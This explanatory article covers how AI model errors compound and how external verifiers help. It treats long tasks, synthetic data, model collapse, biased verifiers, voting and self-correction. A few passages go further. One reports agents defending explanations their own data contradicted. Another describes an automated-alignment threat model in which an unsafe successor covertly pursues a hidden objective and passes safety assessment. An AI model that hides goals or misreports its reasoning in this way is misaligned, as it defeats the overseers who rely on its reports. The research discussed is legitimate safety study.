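# External verification as a check on compounding model errors

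## How errors accumulate and what an external verifier is

External verification is the practice of testing an AI model's output against something the model did not produce. For example, a programmer runs the code that a model wrote, or a researcher opens the paper that it cites. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. They make mistakes, often fluent ones. A mistake does limited damage when a person reads a single answer and decides whether to trust it. It can do more damage when further work builds on the answer, and models now build on their own outputs within long tasks, in the data used to train later models, and in the research used to develop them.

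### How a mistake travels

The most familiar case is a long task done by an agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a file system. The agent may take hundreds of steps, each starting from the text and files that earlier steps left behind. Suppose that in step 3 an agent analysing sales figures reads a column given in thousands of dollars as plain dollars. Every later total and recommendation based on that column will reflect the error, even if the agent does the remaining steps perfectly.

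Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a minimal version of such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Models that reason first can go much further, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps of the same kind in a single turn. How long a task can be before a model fails therefore depends heavily on the model.

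Mistakes can also pass from one model to another through training, because developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source language models, the developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words), in a training set of 22 trillion for most of the models. They left most of the synthetic data unverified, without comparing the maths solutions with reference answers or running the generated code. They reasoned that a strict filter would throw this material away and make the data less varied. This is a reasonable concern, since unchecked text is not necessarily wrong, and a varied collection with some mistakes may train a better model than a small clean one. Synthetic data on this scale is not unusual. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company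 DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for that model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Rephrased text is based on a source document, but the model rephrasing it can still get the source wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the usual training objectives produce errors even when the training data contains none, and that errors in the data can be expected to raise the error rate. An older model's mistakes in the training data therefore add to the errors a new model would have made anyway.

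Feedback can pass on a mistake as well. In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers, and the next round of training favours those it scored highly. If the model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, its next version will give more of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the general problem that biases in producing and judging answers are correlated when the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) do both.

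The last route is through AI research. Frontier models now help develop their successors, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix alignment failures, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend, in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours and came close to the alignment scores of the company's production models. The result is impressive, but the stronger model would have inherited the error if those scores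 had measured the wrong thing.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how such a dependence could repeat itself. Copies of an AI agent, Agent N, work with people on the safety of the next agent, N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. An unnoticed error in one assessment can therefore put an unsafe agent among the researchers who write the next. The argument deliberately leaves out sabotage and relies only on honest mistakes.

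People still help keep model errors from compounding. Anthropic says humans are, for now, better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust, and OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But Anthropic also says that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors.

How easily someone can undo a mistake also matters. In a long task, the wrong step is recorded in a log, and the agent can go back to it. Training spreads a mistake across the weights, so developers cannot delete it like a line of code. A wrong research finding may influence several models before anyone repeats the experiment.

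### The arithmetic

Suppose a task has t steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is p^t. Sinha and colleagues state that this formula assumes accuracy is the same at every step and the model never corrects itself. At 98% accuracy per step, the model completes a 100-step task about 13% of the time. Its chance of success falls to 50% after about 34 steps, compared with about 69 steps at 99% accuracy. One percentage point of accuracy therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, which is why Sinha and colleagues see compounding as much as a benefit as a problem.

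Now add a verifier. Let e be the chance that a step is wrong, here 2%, and c the share of wrong steps that the verifier catches. Each time it catches one, the model does the step again. On any attempt, then, the verifier rejects with probability ec and accepts with probability 1 − ec. The accepted attempts include the wrong ones it missed, which have probability e(1 − c). So the chance that an accepted step is wrong is

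e(1 − c) / (1 − ec).

With c = 0.9 this comes to about 0.2%, and the 100-step task succeeds 82% of the time. With c = 0.5 it comes to about 1%, and success falls to 36%. In both cases, repeating steps adds fewer than two attempts on average over the whole task. But success still falls as tasks get longer. At 1,000 steps, even with a verifier that catches 90% of errors, the model's success rate is back down to 13%. For the model to finish 100 steps correctly 95% of the time, the verifier would have to catch about 97.5% of errors, and for 1,000 steps about 99.75%.

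This is a special case of a model in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It generously assumes that the steps are independent, that the model can retry as often as it needs to, and that the verifier raises no false alarms. If the verifier catches 90% of wrong steps but also rejects half of the right ones, the model needs about twice as many attempts, and success over 100 steps drops from 82% to about 67%. Success drops because the verifier misses as many wrong steps per attempt as before but accepts fewer right ones, so a larger share of the accepted steps are wrong.

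Liu and colleagues show that more retries only make the model less likely to run out of attempts before a candidate passes. They do not change the error rate among accepted steps, because the same model is producing candidates for the same check. Only a better check or a better model changes that rate. If the check is precise enough, a task can succeed even when many candidates are rejected. In a hypothetical example from their paper, the check rejects half of all candidates, at most 0.02% of the accepted ones are wrong, and the model gets up to 12 tries per step. A 100-step task then comes out right more than 95% of the time, with fewer than 200 attempts on average.

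The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues found that some models err more after seeing their own earlier errors, and *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors cluster on a few hard steps. An average error rate hides how much effect this can have. If a model gets a hard step wrong 90% of the time and the verifier catches 90% of errors, then by the same formula 47% of the accepted answers to that step are wrong.

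The formula is a looser guide for training rounds and research. Neither has a fixed number of steps with a clear pass or fail at each, and one bad training example rarely spoils a model the way one bad step spoils a calculation. But c, the share of errors that a check catches before other work builds on them, is still important in both.

### What counts as an external verifier

An external verifier is a test of a model's output whose verdict depends on something the model did not produce. There are five main kinds:

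- Answer matching compares the model's final answer with a reference answer.
- Code execution runs a program that the model wrote, usually against a set of tests.
- Proof checking uses software such as Lean to confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules.
- Retrieval looks up documents and compares the model's claim with their contents.
- An experiment measures something and compares the result with what the model predicted.

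The opposite case is a closed loop, in which a model judges, reuses or learns from its own outputs and no new information comes in from outside. A model that rereads its essay and declares it sound is in a closed loop. (Chen and colleagues use the phrase differently, for a system that no human reviews. An unattended agent that runs tests on its code is closed in their sense, even though the tests may bring in outside information.)

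The distinction between internal and external checks is not always clear. When a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests run outside the model, but the model also chose the expected results, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. A second model acting as judge is separate from the first, but the two may have learned from the same text and make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers above tests, tests above judge models, and a model's own confidence in its answer last.

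Verifiers also make errors. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give an example of a false negative in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. The reference answer is "1/2", the model writes "0.5", and a checker that compares the two as text marks it wrong. What counts as a false positive depends partly on what one wants to test. Accepting a right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a false positive only if the reasoning matters as well as the final answer.

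Some verifiers are one-sided, meaning they can confirm one verdict but not its opposite. A failing test can prove that a program has a bug, because the test is the counterexample, but a passing test proves only that the program handled that case. Proof checkers have the opposite limitation. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but a rejected one does not show that the statement is false, since a different proof might work.

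Most of these checks test whether an output is correct, not whether the model was honest. A model is honest if it reports what its own information supports, including its doubts and failures. It can be honest and still wrong, for example if it relies on an outdated document and names that document. Presenting a guessed number as the result of a calculation is dishonest even if the number is right. Chen and colleagues describe a paper on AI agents that were set to rediscover results in physics simulations. The agents reached the correct answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted, and a check of the answer alone would have passed them. Honesty also matters for compounding errors, because an agent that flags a doubtful step tells whoever comes next where to look.

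### Training on a verifier's verdict

Developers use verifiers to train models as well as to check them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from an automatic check, typically 1 if the answer matches the key or the code passes its tests and 0 if not. The term comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular, as Gupta and Joshi recount. DeepSeek-R1 combined RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each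 wrong one about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards the right ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO's scores depend only on the verifier's verdicts, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about how much external verification matters. Some hold that models cannot keep improving without it. Chen and colleagues state the rule as "no external signal, no reliable improvement", and supporters of this view cite model collapse, in which models degrade as they train repeatedly on their own output. Others think models can find and fix much of their own error by reasoning for longer, which would make external verification one help among several. Bowkis and colleagues take a third view, arguing that the most important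 work in alignment research consists largely of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which experts may disagree, so no verifier is available.

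## The case that improvement needs an external verifier

Those who hold that models cannot keep improving without external verification argue that training a model on its own output adds no new information about the world. Suppose a model writes practice questions, answers them, and trains on its answers. The new version may give the same answers more consistently, but if the old version had a date wrong, and nothing else it had learned conflicted with that date, the new version will have it wrong too.

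### The argument from information

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make this argument formal. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data cannot create new information about whatever the data came from. Let X stand for what the model should learn, such as which answers are correct. The mutual information I(X; model) measures, in bits, how much someone could learn about X by examining the model. In a closed loop the old model produces all the data that trains the new one, so

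I(X; new model) ≤ I(X; old model).

A closed loop can at best preserve the information it has about X, and in practice it usually loses some because samples are finite and training is imperfect. Adding randomness does not help, since a random number carries no information about X.

Now add a signal S from outside, such as the results of running code. The limit becomes

I(X; new model) ≤ I(X; old model) + I(X; S | old model),

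where the last term is what the signal reveals about X beyond what the model already contains. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when both outcomes were equally likely. If a model already passes a certain kind of question 99% of the time, each verdict is worth about 0.08 bits. Verdicts therefore add the most where the model is least sure of passing.

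Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar conclusion from the training objective. A model trained to imitate a body of text does best when it reproduces that text's distribution exactly. If the text is the model's own output, the best result is the same model it started as. Any improvement has to come from something that favours some outputs over others.

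Li and colleagues give an example from their own unfinished work. They trained a judge model to infer a user's unstated requirements from a conversation and to check replies against them. Each round of training used the judge's earlier verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them every round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each critique looked plausible on its own, so nothing inside the loop revealed the problem.

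Zenil and colleagues stress that the theorem restricts how much information a model contains, not how much of that information it can use. A large number already determines its prime factors, so factoring it adds no information in this sense, yet the factors can be very useful to know. Similarly, a model may hold facts that it has never combined, and more computation could bring out their consequences. The inequality allows large gains of that kind, but it rules out a closed loop that keeps learning facts its starting model did not contain.

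A training loop that uses no human data isn't necessarily closed, because it can still have an external verifier. A chess program can generate every game it trains on, but the rules of chess determine who won, and the program cannot change them.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

The best-known evidence for this view is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training generative models on unfiltered output from earlier versions. The outputs drifted away from the original data, and whole categories of output disappeared, as Yi, Liu and colleagues recount in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025).

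Zenil and colleagues show the mechanism in a simple case. A model produces several kinds of output, and the frequencies of those kinds in a sample of N outputs become the next model. Diversity is the chance that two random outputs differ in kind. On average, each round removes 1/N of the remaining diversity, so with N = 100, half is gone after about 69 rounds. A rare kind that is missing from one sample can never come back.

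Critics replied that this setup throws away the real data every round, which developers need not do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models avoid collapse when synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that trains repeatedly on its own predictions. The test error grows steadily and the model's parameters diverge if each round uses only fresh synthetic data, but the error stays within a limit if each round keeps all the earlier data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends starting from a strong model, including real data in every round, and keeping the synthetic share below a limit that depends on the task.

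These replies make model collapse weaker evidence than it first seems. Model collapse shows what happens when a loop receives nothing from outside, and few developers run such a loop. Even K2-Horizon's mostly unverified synthetic data was used in training alongside trillions of tokens of other text. But real data is itself an outside signal, so the replies do not contradict the argument from information. Yi and colleagues also point out that keeping old data stops errors from growing but does not move the model closer to the truth.

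Zenil and colleagues analyse how much real data a loop needs, using a model that blends a share α of the true distribution into each round. The fraction of the original error that survives is the product of (1 − α) over all rounds. No fixed minimum share is needed to remove this error, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. For example, if the real share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, a tenth of the original error remains after 9 rounds and a hundredth after 99. If the share falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains forever. Sampling noise adds a further condition, which is met if the number of real examples per round also keeps growing. These results assume that the real data is unbiased.

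### A closed loop beside a verified one

Zenil and colleagues also compared the two kinds of loop directly. They built 11,250 short rules that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones, and picked 48 of them as hidden targets. For each target, a search program received the first eight digits and then one more in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the new digit came from the program's current best guess at the rule. In the other two loops, an outside source revealed the true digit at some position. The position was random in one loop, and in the other it was where the remaining candidate rules' predictions differed most. The researchers then tested how well each program predicted 64 further digits.

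| Loop | Accuracy on further digits | Hidden rules found | Average rounds to find the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| Outside digit, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| Outside digit, chosen position | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

(The averages count a rule that a program never found as 15 rounds.)

Random guessing would score about 50%, so the closed loop learned almost nothing. Yet in every round of all three loops, the program's best guess fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so a check for consistency alone would have shown no difference between them. The best loop also needed little outside information. Singling out one of 11,250 rules takes about 13.5 bits, and the loop needed eight starting digits and about five more.

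The experiment illustrates the logic well, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is in practice. The closed loop could hardly have done better, since its new evidence was its own guess. The outside source never made a mistake, and the true rule was always among the candidates. The digits are also unusually informative because there are only two possible answers, so ruling one out reveals the right one, whereas a language model told that its essay is wrong still has countless alternatives to try.

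In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a language model with 4 billion parameters proposed its own tasks, and an interpreter, a program that runs code, determined the answers. Training on these tasks and answers roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a fresh exam. This shows that a verified loop can work on a real language model, though again on a single kind of task with an exact verifier.

Chen and colleagues see the same pattern across the papers they surveyed, with more reliable signals accompanying stronger demonstrated self-improvement. This may be partly because improvement is easier to demonstrate on tasks with a reliable check.

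### How many mistakes a verifier can afford

Real verifiers make errors, so the next thing to establish is how many a loop can tolerate. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work this out for questions with two possible answers. Say the model that generates the training data gets a share p of the answers wrong. The verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. After filtering, right and wrong answers stand in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so the right ones are in the majority as long as

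p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the filtered answers always matches the best possible classifier if p is below the threshold, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. Without filtering, the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps every right answer and half of the wrong ones raises it to 67%, and one that keeps every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones raises it to 91%.

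They tested the idea by training a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix (a set of numbers that characterise it). After 200,000 solved examples, it came within 1% of the right answer for about 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was right only 19% of the time. The model often produced a right answer but failed to pick it out, which a verifier can do.

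Retraining confirmed this. A new model trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the model that produced them, while perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model broke even when the verifier let through about half of the wrong answers. The formula is stricter and requires a verifier to reject at least three-quarters of the wrong answers when 80% of all answers are wrong. The likely reason for the difference is that wrong eigenvalues vary, while wrong answers to a two-way question are all the same.

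Results on news summaries were less clear-cut. Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write summaries and tried several ways of choosing which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but the Llama-2 summaries it selected were about as useful for training as a random selection. Llama-2's own selection worked better and produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues explain that many of the news articles were new to the original model, so the loop took in outside information even though Llama-2 both wrote and selected the summaries. That explanation is reasonable, but it shows how hard it can be to tell whether a loop is closed.

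Even a very noisy verifier can be useful. Li and colleagues had a judge model score 1,000 replies 16 times each against lists of requirements. It gave identical verdicts all 16 times for only 24% of the replies. Training on its scores still worked because random errors largely cancel out, whereas errors in a consistent direction add up.

### What happens when the verifier is biased

Yi and colleagues study such consistent errors in linear regression, where the task is to estimate a list of coefficients θ* from data of the form y = x·θ* + noise. The first estimate uses real data. The model then generates its own values of y, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next estimate uses only the accepted values.

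The verifier has a rough idea of where the truth lies. Yi and colleagues represent this as a ball of radius r around a centre θc, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center", and they assume that the truth lies somewhere inside the ball. The verifier accepts a data point if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc.

The verifier accepts y if it is close enough to the value that the verifier's own centre predicts, with σc as an allowance for noise. The model receives only a yes or no. The verifier's bias is the distance between its centre and the truth. Its selectivity depends on r, and it rejects more when r is smaller.

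In a single round, filtering reduces variance but can add bias. The first estimate contains chance error because the real data is limited. Rejecting values far from the verifier's centre removes much of this error, but it also pulls the estimate towards that centre. Their formula for the case of one coefficient shows that a small error in the centre can outweigh the benefit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 100 real data points alone give an average squared error of 0.01. Adding one round with 800 accepted synthetic points, and a verifier that accepts anything within 1 of its centre, cuts this to about 0.0012 if the centre is exactly right, but raises it to about 0.021 if the centre is off by 0.2.

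Over many rounds the bias wins. Yi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable retraining procedure,

E‖θ_k − θc‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θc‖² + noise,

where θ_k is the estimate after k rounds and ρ is a number below 1. The first term is the starting distance from the verifier's centre, and it shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at θc, wherever it began. Selectivity affects how quickly it gets there but not where it ends. If θc is the truth, the model converges to the truth, though even then it needs many rounds, because a single round leaves some error however much data it uses.

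In a simplified example, the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 0.2, and each round halves the model's distance from that centre, with no noise.

| Round | Model starting at 1 | Model starting at 0.1 | Model starting at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | −0.150 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.188 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.194 | 0.156 |
| Eventually | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

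In every round, the model that starts at 1 improves and the one that starts at 0.1 gets worse. The model that starts at −0.5 almost reaches the truth in round 2, but then its error grows eightfold. All three move steadily closer to the verifier's target, so a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think they were all improving.

A one-sided verifier, such as one that rejects values that are too high but never those that are too low, can do more harm than a biased one. Each round removes some high values, which lowers the average and therefore the values produced in the next round. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate eventually falls below any limit. A filter that penalised long answers but never short ones might similarly push a model towards ever shorter answers.

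Their simulations matched the theory. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimate settled at the verifier's centre rather than at the truth. They then tried two settings that the theorem does not cover. The first used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, filtered this output, keeping the best 10% for each digit. The generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality fell severely, and weaker verifiers brought smaller gains or some decline.

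The strongest verifier had learned from all 60,000 images, 120 times as many as the generator, so the new information clearly came from the extra images. Anyone who had those images would do better to train on them directly. Verified retraining makes most sense when the outside knowledge is available only as judgements, such as test results, rather than as training data.

The MNIST runs also used a second measure, based on how well the generator accounts for real test images. The generator improved on this measure for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, while its digits kept getting sharper. The verifier rewarded realistic digits but did nothing to preserve variety.

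The second setting was SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. Yi and colleagues trained it to summarise news and kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, its scores rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, the closed loop did not collapse, but its scores stayed near the starting value. The experiment supports the claim that verification helps, but it does not test where a biased verifier would lead the model, because the human summaries served as both the verifier and the final test. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory assumes a single true answer, which may not exist for language.

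A verifier's bias can affect some errors more than others. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulates a verifier that wrongly accepts one class of errors. A teacher corrects only what the verifier rejects, so the student never receives corrections for that class. These errors made up 33% of the student's answers at the start and about 30% after eight rounds of self-training, while the errors the verifier could detect fell considerably. This result comes from a toy model. When the researchers ran the loop with real models, the student got worse overall.

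Even a perfect verifier can only choose among the answers it receives, so it may help little if those answers barely vary. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that measures every error exactly and accepts answers within a chosen tolerance. The model's starting error shrinks quickly from round to round only if the tolerance is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers. When the answers barely vary, the verifier mostly accepts cases the model already handles well, which leaves the model little to learn. A very strict tolerance can also backfire when training updates only part of the model, because too few examples get through.

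### When a model outgrows its verifier

A verifier's bias matters more when the model is already close to the truth. A verifier centred 0.2 from the truth can improve a model that is off by 1 but worsen one that is off by 0.1. Yi and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST. When the generator had already learned from all 60,000 real images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented the collapse that happened without filtering.

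*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes using an external verifier as relocating collapse, in which the model drifts towards the verifier's biases instead of its own. It still counts this as an advantage, because developers can estimate a verifier's error by testing it on difficult held-out cases. They can do this only where they know the right answers. Without such a measurement, they cannot tell whether another round of training will bring the model closer to the truth or further from it.

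The obvious remedy of improving the verifier along with the model carries a risk. Li and colleagues warn that a judge that changes with the model stops being an outside signal, as their drifting judge did. Zenil and colleagues agree that the evaluator is the hard part, since a system that keeps expanding into new fields will need new ways to evaluate its work. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) hypothesize that lasting self-improvement depends instead on whether a system can form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that current models can do this. Such a description could help a model find its own faults but would not tell it anything new about the world. By the argument from information, a verifier with more information than the model and its current verifier combined has to get the extra information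 from outside too.

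## The case that models can correct many of their own errors

Many of the mistakes that ruin a long task have little to do with missing knowledge, so a model may be able to correct them even if, according to the argument from information, it can learn only so much from its own output. A model that adds up a column wrongly can usually add correctly, and if it did the sum five times and kept the most common total, it might well get the right answer without outside help. The p^t formula leaves out this kind of correction because it treats the first wrong step as final. People who trust internal checking more expect models to avoid much of the decline by comparing repeated attempts, rereading their own work, and learning in training how to correct it.

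### Voting on every step

The most striking evidence comes from Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, produce the whole solution without a wrong move.

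Meyerson and colleagues split the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. For each move, the system collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. It also throws out replies that break the required format or run too long, because the researchers noticed that replies tend to get longer when the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

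Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote gives a run of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. This ratio is the same for every such pair of runs, so the chance of a right decision is

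1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If a model is right 90% of the time on each step (p = 0.9) and voting continues until one answer leads by three (k = 3), the vote is right about 99.86% of the time and takes fewer than four replies per step on average. Voting raises the model's chance of completing 100 steps correctly from about 0.003% to 87%.

Even with 99.86% accuracy per step, a million-step task would almost certainly fail, but the required vote lead grows slowly with task length. When each vote has a 90% chance of being right, each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate about ninefold, so a task nine times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. A lead of 8 would give the million-step task a success rate of about 98%. GPT-4.1-mini needed a lead of only 3 because it erred on roughly one move in a thousand.

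Splitting the task into small steps matters as much as voting. Replies count as agreeing only if they match exactly, and two replies that each cover hundreds of moves rarely do. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reliable voting rises exponentially with the number of steps per reply. Sinha and colleagues found a related problem in their running-total task, where majority voting only marginally lengthened the tasks models could complete when they had to do many additions in a single turn.

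People supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment tests how reliably a model carries out a plan. Few real projects come with either. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models divide up tasks themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Voting helps only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The right answer doesn't need a majority, because 40% of replies is enough if the wrong ones are all different. But if a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by 3 votes lowers its accuracy on that step to 23%. If the model is right 10% of the time, the same rule lowers its accuracy to 0.14%. Requiring a larger lead lowers accuracy further in both cases.

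Towers of Hanoi is close to the ideal case. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step was wrong in both runs. But in the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, and some steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. Discarding badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

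The condition fails in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. *LEAD* tested OpenAI's o4-mini on it, again with one move per call and a required lead of 3. With 11 pieces a side (143 moves), 76% of runs succeeded, but with 12 (168 moves), only 16% did. The 25 extra moves cannot explain such a drop. On a few moves, the model was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake, so that mistake won the vote.

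The model could still correct some of these mistakes. When the first replies disagreed, the LEAD system had the model plan eight moves ahead, from the current position and the one before it, and put the results to a vote. Looking ahead gives the model a chance to notice that a move causes problems later. Success with 12 pieces a side rose from 16% to 56%. Different models also struggled on largely different moves, which suggests that a panel of models could outvote some errors that one model repeats.

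### When a model's own mistakes lead to more

Voting one step at a time also keeps earlier mistakes out of the model's context, the text it reads before producing the next answer. In an ordinary conversation or agent run, the model's past answers remain in that context. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving models invented histories of the running-total task, setting the share of earlier answers that were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100.

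The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a transcript full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more probable. Larger models did better with long histories that contained no errors, but even models with over 200 billion parameters got worse as the share of errors rose. So after such a model makes a mistake, it will tend to make more over the rest of a long task than a constant error rate would predict.

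However, this effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, so they worked out each turn afresh. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

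### Asking a model to check its own answer

Intrinsic self-correction is when a model reviews and revises its answer with no new information. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way, and sometimes made them worse. That result remains highly influential, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites it among the most consequential critical findings. More recent experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the task.

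In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that meets a list of logical conditions. Such a set can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% correct. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases.

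Results were much weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. The difference makes sense because a satisfiability problem states the conditions that an answer must meet, so the model can check its answer against something it did not write. An exam question on an obscure fact gives the model nothing similar to check against, and a model that misremembers the fact is likely to misremember it again.

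How much a model has to lose also matters. Let A be its accuracy before revision, the recovery rate the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate the share of right answers that it spoils. Then, as Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, points out,

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate.

Llama-3.1-8B initially answered only 17% of a set of school maths problems correctly. Revision fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. A model that started at 80% and had the same two rates would lose about 8 points. Self-correction can therefore become harmful as a model improves, unless the share of right answers it spoils also falls.

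Zhang tested 29 models with publicly downloadable weights on three sets of questions. Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set, including 20 of the 28 that used yes-or-no questions about a passage. Forceful instructions to change the answer did more harm than neutral ones. Test conditions varied between models, and some models ran out of space to reason, so these counts are only a rough guide to how often revision lowers accuracy.

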